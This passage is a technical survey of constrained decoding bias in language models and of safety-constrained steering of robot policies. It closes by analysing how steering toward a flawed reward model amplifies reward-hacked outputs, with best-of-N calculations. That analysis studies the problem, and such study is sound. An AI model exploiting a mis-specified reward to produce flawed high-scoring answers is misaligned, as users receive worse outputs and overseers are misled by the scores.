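Autoregressive language models allow a simpler kind of steering than running a population of particles, called token masking or constrained decoding. At each step, the sampler removes the tokens that would break the constraint and draws from the rest. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that open-source tools and commercial services such as OpenAI's rely on this method. Every text that masking completes is valid, but the distribution of these texts generally doesn't match the conditional target, because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to reach one.

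### How masking works

The constraint is usually a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid in, for example, the data format JSON or the database language SQL. A parser uses the text so far to determine which tokens can come next. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the exact condition: the mask should remove a token only if no valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token. The sampler then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, called the allowed mass, A, in this section.

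A correct mask always leaves a way to complete a valid output, but the model may still not finish one. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening JSON braces. Each brace is allowed because enough closing braces could follow, but the output is invalid if the model reaches its token limit before closing them. Their mask prevents this by also removing tokens that would leave too little room for a valid ending.

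### The five-bit example

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang et al., 2024) demonstrated the bias, and *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) adapts one of its examples. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid.

| String | Unsteered | Conditional target | Masking |
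|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Both 0 and 1 are allowed at the first step, so masking leaves their probabilities at 1/2. After a 0, the mask forces every later bit to be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2. The total variation distance between the masked distribution and the conditional target is 0.44. Rejection sampling would produce the correct proportions with an average of 1.9 draws per accepted string.

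For any valid string x, the probability under masking is

p(x) / (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ),

where Aₜ is the allowed mass at step t. A string therefore gains probability whenever the mask removes likely tokens along its path. For 00000, the allowed mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so masking multiplies its probability by 16. For the strings starting with 1, the mask never removes anything.

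### The correct next-token rule

The missing quantity is the lookahead function h, which for a hard constraint is the probability that the finished text will be valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the correct probability of the next token v after a prefix y:

p(v | y, C) = p(v | y) × h(yv) / h(y).

In the example, h is 17/32 before the first bit, 1/16 after a 0, and 1 after a 1. Under the rule, the first bit is 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17, which is the correct value.

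Masking treats h as 1 for every allowed token. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that a masked step is exact only when h is the same for all the allowed tokens. They also show that speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, doesn't remove the bias. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them to preserve the large model's distribution. If that distribution is masked, the method preserves it along with its bias.

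Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number usually grows exponentially with length. Nie and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as programs. (#P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.) The proof uses a model that picks every symbol uniformly at random. For that model, h is the number of valid continuations divided by the total number, so a fast way to compute h would also quickly count the strings in a grammar.

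Short lists are an exception. Nie and colleagues eliminated the bias by computing h exactly for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings. For larger sets, the sampler can estimate h by letting the model finish the text several times from each candidate token. In a toy-model test on bracket strings, eight such trials per candidate cut the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but required about 86 model evaluations for each token written.

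### How large the bias can be

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a realistic failure in *AdapTrack*. A code model had to complete a call that computes a matrix's rank in the machine-learning library PyTorch 2.0. It gave 57.44% probability to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

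The mask had to allow the first token, `matrix`, because some valid names begin with it. Once the model had written `matrix_`, the mask removed `rank`, which held 99.59% of the probability. As a result, `matrix_power` got 57.70% and the right answer got 20.12%. Masking made `matrix_power` almost 3 times as likely as the right answer, which had been about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power` without the mask.

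Nie and colleagues measured larger errors on strings of balanced brackets with a maximum length of 16 and depth of three. Without masking, the language model Qwen3-8B had about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid string. With masking, the total variation distance between its output distribution and the conditional target was 0.996, so the two barely overlapped. On JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

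On the same brackets, masking made the toy model's strings longer and more deeply nested than they should have been, with an average length of 5.85 characters instead of the correct 2.77. The mask often allows an opening bracket even when the model is unlikely to close it properly, and then forces the model to finish the structure.

### Ways to repair the bias

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns h from its own earlier outputs. It starts by assuming that h is 1 everywhere, so it generates its first output with ordinary masking. It then records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of h for the prefixes of that output. In the five-bit example, generating 00000 once corrects the estimate for the prefix 0 from 1 to 1/16, and later outputs have the right proportions.

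ASAp reaches the conditional target in the limit, but it lowers its estimates only for branches it has visited. Its estimates for unvisited branches stay too high in the meantime, so the distribution can get worse before it improves. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the method slows down when there are many possible errors, because it has to discover each one. The related method in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also stores invalid prefixes but produces each sample by rejection instead of masking. This makes its samples exact, though it has to discard some attempts.

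Sequential Monte Carlo can use masking as its proposal and correct the proportions with weights. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Multiplying a particle's weight by the allowed mass at each step cancels the denominator in the formula for masking, so the correction is simple to compute. In the five-bit example, 00000 gets a weight of 1/16 and every other valid string gets 1. Drawing ten masked strings and choosing one in proportion to these weights gives 00000 about 7.2% of the time, close to the correct 5.9%.

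In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) add checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running a partly written program on a test case or checking that the columns in a database query belong to the right tables. The checks run only on the particles and rarely take more than about 30 milliseconds per token. The number of particles needed for a good approximation can still grow exponentially with the target's divergence from the masked distribution.

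Better proposals reduce that number. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a simpler kind of sequence model, to imitate the language model. They then calculate the simpler model's chance of finishing validly and use it as an estimate of h. Their samples approached the target with significantly fewer particles than when masking supplied the proposals. The method requires a constraint that a finite automaton can check, so it can't handle unlimited nesting.

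Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) revises one complete text repeatedly instead of running a population. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the procedure is:

1. Generate a valid text w with masking.
2. Cut w at a random position and use masking to write a new ending, which gives another valid text w′.
3. Replace w with w′ with probability min{1, [p(w′) q(w | w′)] / [p(w) q(w′ | w)]}, where q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w.
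4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, so the unknown Z cancels. Every intermediate text is valid, and the distribution moves steadily towards the conditional target. If each proposal in the five-bit example rewrites the whole string, the probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 6.9% after five and 5.9% after ten. Each step takes up to one extra generation.

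AdapTrack corrects the text during generation. Like ASAp, it keeps an optimistic estimate of h for each prefix, but it can also undo earlier choices when an estimate falls. In the PyTorch example, finding that `matrix_rank` is invalid lowers the probability that `matrix` should have from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps that token with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks another.

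In the five-bit example, this gives 00000 a probability of exactly 1/17 on the first output. Li and colleagues' general proof covers the relative probabilities of the sequences that AdapTrack has explored. On their main test, AdapTrack called the model 20% more often than masking did for an old version of a library and 60% more often for a new one.

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, avoids repeated sampling by training a small model to predict h. The model's inputs are the candidate token and the current position in the grammar and in any partly written keyword, which a masking tool already tracks. It is trained on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, each labelled by whether the finished text was valid. At generation time, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction and rescales. The mask still guarantees valid syntax, but SHIM isn't guaranteed to converge to the conditional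 target, because two texts at the same position in the grammar can have different values of h.

### Divergence from the conditional target

The table gives results for SHIM with the language model Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for bit-vector expressions, a formal notation for operations on binary numbers. The divergences are averages over the grammars, calculated from Özgü and colleagues' individual results.

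| Method | Average KL from target | Grammars where it beat masking | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | – | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 3 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 7 | 2.45 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 12 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 11 | 3.64 |

ASAp did worse than the masking it was meant to correct, although Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it took too much computation. Logistic regression was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoided some of the long endings that masking forces. It beat masking on three of four database queries and did worse on the only one that joined two tables.

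Both the training and the test depend on the unmasked model producing some valid outputs. For the bracket strings, 1,000 outputs would almost certainly include no valid ones, so SHIM would have no valid examples to learn from in one of the cases where masking is most biased.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also found that ASAp converges slowly. After ten steps on bit-vector problems, their MCMC variant that rewrites the whole text had a divergence 5.1 times lower than masking's and 8.7 times lower than ASAp's. They measured divergence from the base model, which exceeds divergence from the conditional target by the constant −log Z. This constant doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the ratios only a rough guide.

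Differences are safer than ratios here because the constant cancels. In Li and colleagues' tests with 2,000 samples per problem, AdapTrack's divergence was 2.1 lower than masking's on string-processing problems and 3.0 lower on sentence parsing, but only 0.1 lower on bit-vector problems. ASAp's divergence was 0.7 higher than masking's on the string problems and no lower on parsing.

Loula and colleagues estimated SMC's divergence from the target on one representative problem in each of four domains. Leaving out the weight correction made the match significantly worse in all four.

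### Accuracy on the task

Matching the conditional target more closely helps only if the model gives good answers more probability than bad ones. Loula and colleagues tested this with ten particles per problem. In the goal-inference task, the model translated a described goal into a formal planning language. The molecule scores measure drug-likeness, and the other two columns show accuracy.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Database queries |
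|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Masking with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Full SMC with extra checks | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

Correcting the weights helped a little on two tasks and made no significant difference on the third. The larger gains came with the extra checks and resampling. Because the checks also reject outputs that the grammar accepts, full SMC has a different target distribution, and most of its lead over masking does not reflect masking's bias. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias may be less severe in these domains than in ordinary prose.

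Extra checks can also make up for a weak model. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*, McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026) steered a model with 0.5 billion parameters to use a chosen English construction, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb. Its success rate rose from 58% to 98%. They kept only the highest-weighted particle, so the result measures how often the output met the constraint, not how closely the outputs matched the target's proportions.

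AdapTrack gives cleaner evidence that the bias itself can reduce accuracy, because it uses the same constraint as masking. Li and colleagues asked code models to call TensorFlow functions that had been given longer names in a new version. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's first answer was correct. The first two rows use exact matches, and the last two use standard programming tests.

| Test | No steering | Masking | AdapTrack |
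|---|---|---|---|
| Moved functions, artificial prompts | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Moved functions, real code | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The first test was designed to provoke the failure, since the old name often starts like a valid one. The gains on ordinary programming were much smaller, and other models gained even less. On MBPP, StarCoder2 scored 54.4% with AdapTrack and 52.1% with masking, but 56.7% with no steering. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to faults in the constraint checker, which correcting the proportions cannot fix.

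Fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many inputs to find bugs, depends more on variety than on a single best answer. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 starting inputs per method for the database engine SQLite and ran a standard fuzzer for an hour. The inputs had to follow a strict grammar, which only two of 500 unmasked outputs satisfied. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the program's branches with masked inputs, 29.9% with ASAp's and 33.7% with those from the best MCMC variant.

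But lower divergence did not always mean better coverage of the program. ASAp's inputs were further from the conditional target than those generated with masking, but they reached more branches. Among the MCMC variants, the one furthest from the target reached the most branches.

### When plain masking does little harm

Masking distorts a model little when the model nearly always satisfies the constraint anyway. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their sum, which is at most 1, so it never gives a valid text x less than its original probability, p(x) = Z × p_C(x). Here Z is the probability that an unmasked output is valid, and p_C is the conditional target. The total variation distance between the masked distribution and p_C is therefore at most 1 − Z, and KL(p_C ‖ masked) is at most −log Z. If 95% of unmasked outputs are valid, the distance is at most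 0.05. Loula and colleagues left out the grammar mask for Python because their model already wrote valid syntax reliably.

A low Z doesn't always mean that masking is harmful. Suppose a model usually begins with a polite sentence, but the format requires an opening brace. The brace is the only possible first token under both the mask and the conditional target, so masking causes no distortion at that step. Masking is also accurate when several tokens are allowed and the model is about equally likely to finish validly after each. Nie and colleagues found only small errors for a simple pattern of one or more a's followed by one or more b's.

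Masking's distortion varies widely even among the similar bit-vector grammars. Its divergence from the target was 0.52 on the worst of the 14 and 0.006 on the best, where ASAp raised it to 0.148. An engineer can estimate Z by sampling without the mask and measuring the share of outputs that are valid. If the share is high, a repair has little to correct. If it is low, comparing masked outputs with rejection samples can show whether the mask is distorting the proportions, provided that valid outputs are common enough to collect.

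## What happens when robot policies are steered at run time?

A robot policy samples a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of it, and the policy then samples another chunk based on new camera images. Steering one chunk therefore also changes the policy's next input. An off-distribution chunk may avoid an obstacle but miss the drawer handle. It may also leave the arm in a position that no demonstration reached, where even unsteered samples become unreliable.

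### An early measurement of the trade-off

In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) let people steer a frozen diffusion policy by clicking on a point, sketching a path or pushing the arm. In a toy kitchen, the person saw which skill the policy had started and tried to switch it to another. The table shows how often the robot attempted the intended skill, how often it carried out a skill successfully, and how often it did both.

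| Steering | Intended skill | Successful execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Weak gradient guidance | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm nearly always changed the skill, but it often left the arm in a position where the policy failed. Stochastic sampling did best overall. It repeats the guided denoising step several times at each noise level, adding fresh noise in between, so the policy has more chances to correct the motion.

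The timing of guidance also matters. When Wang and colleagues applied guidance at every denoising step in a simulated block-stacking task, the robot picked the intended block 86% of the time, but only 15% of executions succeeded. When they switched guidance off for the second half of denoising, those figures were 83% and 84%. The early steps determine which block the arm goes to, and the later ones determine the details of the motion.

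### Filtering the finished action

The simplest way to add a safety constraint is to leave the sampler alone and correct its output. Many such filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is clear of an obstacle and zero at contact. The filter finds the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) sets how fast the robot may approach. If h is the distance in metres and α(h) = 10h, the robot may close in at up to 1 metre per second from 10 cm away, but only 10 cm per second from 1 cm away. This is a projection onto the actions that meet the barrier condition.

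In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to the policy π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles. When the policy controlled both position and rotation, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because collisions had been knocking objects into the robot's way. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

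Hu and colleagues describe a "safety-induced distribution shift" in some of the failures. The filter can lift the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy may behave erratically and never get back to the goal.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this shift on a real robot arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They ran each combination of task, model and training data 20 times, with an obstacle blocking the shortest path in every run. In the table, success means completing the task, even if the arm hit the obstacle.

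| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without collision | Sponge into basket: π0.5 / GR00T | Closing a drawer: π0.5 / GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual path | No | 0% | 30% / 35% | 45% / 70% |
| Usual path | Yes | 100% | 5% / 40% | 5% / 40% |
| Varied paths, none blocked | Yes | 100% | 65% / 75% | 75% / 70% |
| Paths around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75% / 75% | 90% / 90% |

The filter prevented every collision but nearly eliminated π0.5's successes. Retraining π0.5 on the same number of more varied demonstrations restored them, which supports the idea that the filter had been pushing the arm into unfamiliar states. Part of the gain may also have come from the filter having less to correct, since π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle in 80% of sponge runs even without the filter.

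*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) uses a filter that brakes along the policy's intended path, which can keep the robot out of unfamiliar states. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot that only brakes cannot get around a stationary obstacle.

### Barriers inside the sampler

Other methods apply barriers while the policy generates the action. SafeDiffuser solves a small optimisation problem at every denoising step to move the sample into the allowed set and keep it there. SafeFlowMatcher alternates between predicting the finished path and correcting it with a barrier. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the barrier condition between consecutive positions on the planned path, so it limits the robot's physical approach to an obstacle. It uses gradient updates with adjustable penalties instead of solving a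 separate optimisation problem at each denoising step.

Evidence that applying constraints during sampling works better than a final filter is still limited. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) tested this approach on Hu and colleagues' benchmark in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*. Averaged over the benchmark's eight object-handling scenarios, their method avoided collisions in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 74.8% for AEGIS, and completed the task in 85.8%, compared with 80.3%. But its episodes averaged 306 steps, compared with 201 for AEGIS. In some scenarios the average exceeded Hu and colleagues' 300-step limit, so the new method seems to have had more time to finish.

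### How CS-Pi works

CS-Pi, the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, uses projection to decide where to sample next rather than what to execute. It works as follows:

1. Draw a chunk from the unmodified policy.
2. Find the nearest allowed chunk and measure the distance δ to it. If δ is within a small tolerance, execute the draw as it is.
3. Otherwise, mix the projected chunk with fresh noise, as n × projection + (1 − n) × noise, where n = k / (k + δ).
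4. Run the policy from that noise level to get a new draw, and return to step 2.

If no draw passes within a set number of rounds (five in the shelf test below), CS-Pi can execute the projection of the last draw. Predict-Project-Renoise uses a similar cycle at every noise level, while CS-Pi corrects only finished samples and needs no gradient through the network.

The ratio of noise to signal in step 3 is δ/k, so a draw that was far from the allowed set gets more noise. In an idealised version, the next draw has a density proportional to

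p(a) × exp(−‖a − c‖² / (2(δ/k)²)),

where c is the projected chunk, shifted slightly by the random noise. This is the base distribution seen through a window of width δ/k. As k approaches zero, the window becomes infinitely wide and CS-Pi turns into rejection sampling. As k grows, the window closes around the projection.

In the example of a standard normal number that must be at least 1, a draw of −0.5 has δ = 1.5. With k = 1 and a perfect flow model, the next draw has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so it passes 30% of the time, compared with 16% for a fresh draw. With k = 50, the mean is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.03. About half of these draws pass, but nearly all of those lie between 1 and 1.1, where only 14% of samples from the conditional target fall. A large k therefore makes sampling fast but recreates much of projection's pile-up at the boundary.

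In general, the first draw passes with probability Z, and it then follows the conditional target, p_C, exactly. CS-Pi's output distribution is therefore

Z × p_C + (1 − Z) × (the distribution of repaired draws),

and its total variation distance from the conditional target is at most 1 − Z, apart from the small tolerance. On the real robot, the first draw passed in 73.9% of 1,879 chunks, so on average at most about a quarter of the probability for each chunk could be in the wrong place.

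The repaired draws may not have the right proportions. In the example with the blocked gap, the window ends up on the nearest side, even if the demonstrators rarely used that side. If the blocked runs split evenly, the robot goes left 60% of the time instead of 75%.

### Moving from a blocked route to an open one

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared CS-Pi with exact rejection sampling on a small two-dimensional problem. The policy had two equal clusters, and the constraint blocked the left one. Of 500 first draws, 241 landed in the blocked cluster.

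| Method | Blocked draws moved to the open cluster | Median change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 92.5% | −0.03 |
| CS-Pi | 85.9% | −0.08 |
| Projection | 0% | −3.56 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0% | −3.56 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | −6.42 |

All five methods returned allowed samples every time. Projection and the barrier methods moved each sample just outside the blocked region, where the policy rarely generates samples, while CS-Pi usually returned samples from the other cluster. CS-Pi used about as many network evaluations as rejection sampling, since half of all draws were already allowed. Because only one cluster was open, the test could not show whether CS-Pi divides its samples correctly among several open clusters.

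### Results on three robot tasks

The main comparisons used three tasks. In the two-dimensional task, an agent had to reach a goal past new obstacles, with 200 runs in each of six layouts. In the simulated shelf task, an arm had to move a cube from a shelf to a table, with 150 trials over five obstacle arrangements. In the hardware task, a robot running π0.5 had to put an apple on a plate, with 20 trials per method over two layouts. Safe success means completing the task without a collision. Log-likelihoods are means per dimension, except that SafeDiffuser's shelf result is a median because a few extreme chunks distorted the mean.

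| Method | 2D: safe success | 2D: log-likelihood | Shelf: safe success | Shelf: log-likelihood | Hardware: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.2% | 1.66 | 3.3% | 15.02 | 10% |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2% | 1.49 | 32.0% | 10.42 | 25% |
| Trust Sampling | 34.9% | 1.43 | 53.3% | 12.23 | 20% |
| Rejection, limited redraws | 79.4% | 1.66 | 34.7% | 14.22 | – |
| Projection | 99.8% | −85.89 | 55.3% | 11.41 | 40% |
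| SafeDiffuser | 100.0% | 1.44 | 13.3% | 7.50 | – |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2% | −463 | 44.7% | 10.90 | – |
| CS-Pi | 99.0% | 1.53 | 81.3% | 17.96 | 55% |

In two dimensions, projection almost always succeeded even though its log-likelihood fell sharply, because reaching a goal on an open plane does not require a natural-looking path. The path matters more when taking a cube from a shelf. Guidance collided in only 0.7% of shelf trials, compared with 3.3% for CS-Pi, but it completed the pick and place in only 32.0%, compared with 84.7% for CS-Pi. It avoided collisions mostly by moving the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. SafeDiffuser, which was perfect in two dimensions, completed the pick and place in only 16.7% of shelf trials.

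CS-Pi's lead over projection on the shelf is too large to be chance, although 81.3% is probably a little high. Four more evaluations with the same setting gave between 70.7% and 78.7%. CS-Pi was the only method allowed a final projection when its samples failed. Without that step, it scored 74.0%, still well ahead of the rest. The step mattered more in a separate test with 16 spheres to avoid, where CS-Pi scored 91.8% with it and 69.9% without it, compared with 62.1% for the projection method.

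On hardware, CS-Pi succeeded 11 times, projection 8 times and guidance 5 times. If CS-Pi and projection were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between them would still appear about half the time, so this test does not show which is better. The final projection was also less reliable on the real arm, where the planned motion typically still overlapped an obstacle by about 1 cm afterward.

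Switching between routes probably contributed little to the shelf result. With k = 50, n averaged 0.994 in the first round, so CS-Pi added hardly any noise and each new draw stayed close to the projection. Running only the last fraction of the flow seems to be enough to turn a projected chunk into a usable motion.

CS-Pi can also handle graded preferences by replacing projection with a step that balances satisfying the preference against staying near the draw. In 90 simulated runs, it reached a target with the gripper close to vertical 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guidance. A robot arm can put its gripper in the same place with different sets of joint angles, but the average of two such sets can put the gripper somewhere else. In one example, the average put it 31 cm from the target, and guidance would have computed its gradient at that average. With CS-Pi, the gripper moved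 smoothly, but the peak acceleration of the joints was about 14 times higher than without steering.

### High likelihood is not a match

CS-Pi's mean log-likelihood on the shelf, 17.96, was higher than the unsteered policy's 15.02. Bhattacharya and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of plausibility, but it does not show that CS-Pi samples from the conditional target, because returning the likeliest allowed chunk every time would also score highly. The difference may also partly reflect the different states the methods visit, since a policy may assign higher likelihoods to its actions while placing a cube than while searching for one.

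The medians show a different pattern from the means. CS-Pi's median log-likelihood was 9.68, slightly below the unsteered policy's 10.00, so a minority of very likely chunks must have raised its mean. Chunks that ended in a final projection because CS-Pi had failed to repair them had a higher median (14.70) than those that passed normally (9.36). On hardware, guidance had the highest log-likelihood of any method, including no steering, but succeeded in a quarter of its trials.

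Another reason for caution is that Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their own method, although they tuned the baselines' main settings. Their theory covers one round under ideal sampling and does not prove that repeated rounds converge. Their main comparisons also leave out sequential Monte Carlo, the leading alternative with a known target distribution.

### Posterior sampling with BayesFP

BayesFP, by Sirigiri and colleagues, targets the tilted distribution, with a penalty for collisions and other costs in place of a reward. It uses Feynman–Kac weights to correct its gradient guidance and to choose which motion the robot carries out.

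Ordinary guidance is nearly the same method without the weights, so comparing the two shows roughly what the weights contribute. JM2D, another baseline, samples a motion together with the output of a separate planner. The table shows how often the robot completed the task, including runs in which it hit something.

| Task and policy | No steering | Guidance | JM2D | BayesFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
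| Moving a can (Diffusion Policy) | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Two-arm handover (Diffusion Policy) | 12% | 38% | 46% | 56% |
| Objects, cylindrical obstacle (GR00T) | 58% | 72% | 84% | 84% |
| Objects, V-shaped obstacle (GR00T) | 42% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Four unfamiliar tasks, average (π0.5) | 8.8% | 14.8% | 17.3% | 22.5% |

The handover shows why it helps to weight whole motions. The obstacle stood where the two arms had to meet, and methods that push a finished motion away from an obstacle often sent the arms to opposite sides of it, which avoided the obstacle but made the handover impossible. With the V-shaped obstacle, BayesFP matched JM2D on task completion but had a lower collision rate, at 14% compared with 25% for JM2D and 43% for guidance.

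On a real arm, BayesFP cut collisions with a mug from 98% of runs to 6%, and the arm still completed every run. In another test, the arm had learned to put an object in either of two mugs, and the constraint ruled out the left one. With BayesFP, the arm chose the right-hand mug every time, up from 72%, and completed 92% of runs, up from 64%. Both tests compared BayesFP only with no steering.

Sirigiri and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a motion that breaks the constraints or has a poor cost is at most

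C exp(−|β|ε/2) + d + B/K,

where |β| is the strength of the penalty, K is the number of particles, and C, ε, d and B do not depend on K. The first term shrinks as the penalty grows. But a very strong penalty puts nearly all the probability on the lowest-cost motions, so this guarantee concerns safety and cost rather than fidelity to the demonstrations.

In the simplest BayesFP test, success levelled off at about four particles, though the paper recommends at least eight for harder obstacles and real robots. With so few particles, BayesFP may find a good motion without sampling motions in the target distribution's proportions, which none of the tests measured. If the policy almost never produces a low-cost motion, the weights carry little information and BayesFP falls back on ordinary guidance, with the same risk of off-distribution samples. BayesFP also needs a differentiable cost, while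 CS-Pi needs a way to find the nearest allowed chunk. The work covered here does not compare the two methods directly, and their results on different tasks do not show which is better.

### Why safe chunks do not make a safe run

Even a perfect sampler for each chunk would not sample correctly from whole runs. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derive the correct distribution for the current action a, given everything the robot has done so far:

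target(a | past) ∝ p(a | past) × E[exp(−J) | past, a],

where J is the cost from now until the end of the run. The second factor is the lookahead function again, now covering the rest of the run. A sampler that checks only the current chunk leaves out everything after it, just as token masking does for text.

Suppose a robot's policy chooses between two aisles with equal probability. Both are clear at the entrance but have a pallet further along, which the policy would get past 10% of the time in the left aisle and 90% in the right. If the constraint applies to the whole run, the robot should take the right aisle 90% of the time. Constraining one chunk at a time leaves the choice at 50%, because both first chunks are allowed. Half the runs then enter the left aisle, where 90% of the policy's continuations are blocked. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that CS-Pi cannot recover if the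 policy commits to a route with no safe continuation.

Barrier functions help with part of the problem. The version that Zhang and colleagues use requires the safety margin at the next step to be at least (1 − α) times the current one. With α = 0.2, a robot 10 cm from an obstacle must still be at least 8 cm away after the next step. This slows the approach and can prevent a crash, but it does not direct the robot to the better aisle. A robot that stops in front of the pallet keeps satisfying the barrier condition but never finishes its task.

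Jiang and colleagues estimate the missing factor with two methods. One simulates 32 or 64 possible continuations a few steps ahead and needs no extra training. The other trains a network, called a critic, to predict the risk of future collisions. Both methods steer a policy that produces one action at a time, so they can also react before a chunk of actions would have ended.

Fast reactions and lookahead helped in different situations. When an obstacle chased the arm in a simulated pushing task, two chunk-based policies succeeded 12% and 8% of the time. The step-by-step policy succeeded 30% of the time with a simple force pushing the arm away from the obstacle, 30% with the critic, and 36% with simulated continuations. Most of the gain over the chunk-based policies must come from reacting sooner, since the simple force involves no lookahead.

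Lookahead mattered much more when fixed obstacles lay across the usual path. In a can-moving task, the same step-by-step policy succeeded 14% of the time with the simple force, 51% with simulated continuations and 78% with the critic. A chunk-based diffusion policy with ordinary guidance also reached 51%, so the simulated continuations, which looked only a few steps ahead, gave no advantage over it. The critic did better, but it had trained on the relevant kinds of obstacles, and its collision score is a practical substitute for the exact lookahead function.

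Some collisions remained even with the critic. Jiang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the base policy, because reweighting learned motions cannot easily produce an evasive movement that the demonstrations never contained.

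## When does steering produce reward-hacked outputs?

If the score used to define a target is wrong, even a perfect sampler reproduces the error. More particles and better weights bring samples closer to the target, which can correct overshoot from gradient guidance but may worsen the damage from a wrong score.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers share a flaw, and the reward model mistakenly scores them five points above all the others. The tilted target gives the flawed answers 11% of the probability at λ = 0.5, 60% at λ = 1 and 99.6% at λ = 2. An exact sampler would return flawed answers at these rates, and a sampler that tilted less than the target requires would return fewer of them.

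### How far best-of-N moves

Best-of-N is the simplest setting for studying wrong scores, because it uses the score only to rank complete outputs. Let u be an output's rank under the proxy reward, from 0 for the lowest-scoring output to 1 for the highest. If there are no ties, the ranks of unsteered samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The density of its rank is therefore N u^(N−1), and this is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the base probability of an output at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the divergence from the base distribution:

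KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256. Ties can only lower it, so the formula is an upper bound in general.

The slow growth understates how strongly best-of-N favors the very highest-ranked outputs, which become N times as likely. Best-of-N returns an output from the top 1% of the ranking with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for N = 16 and 92% for N = 256. If the proxy is wrong only about that top 1%, the error has little effect when N is small but affects most of the returned outputs when N is large.

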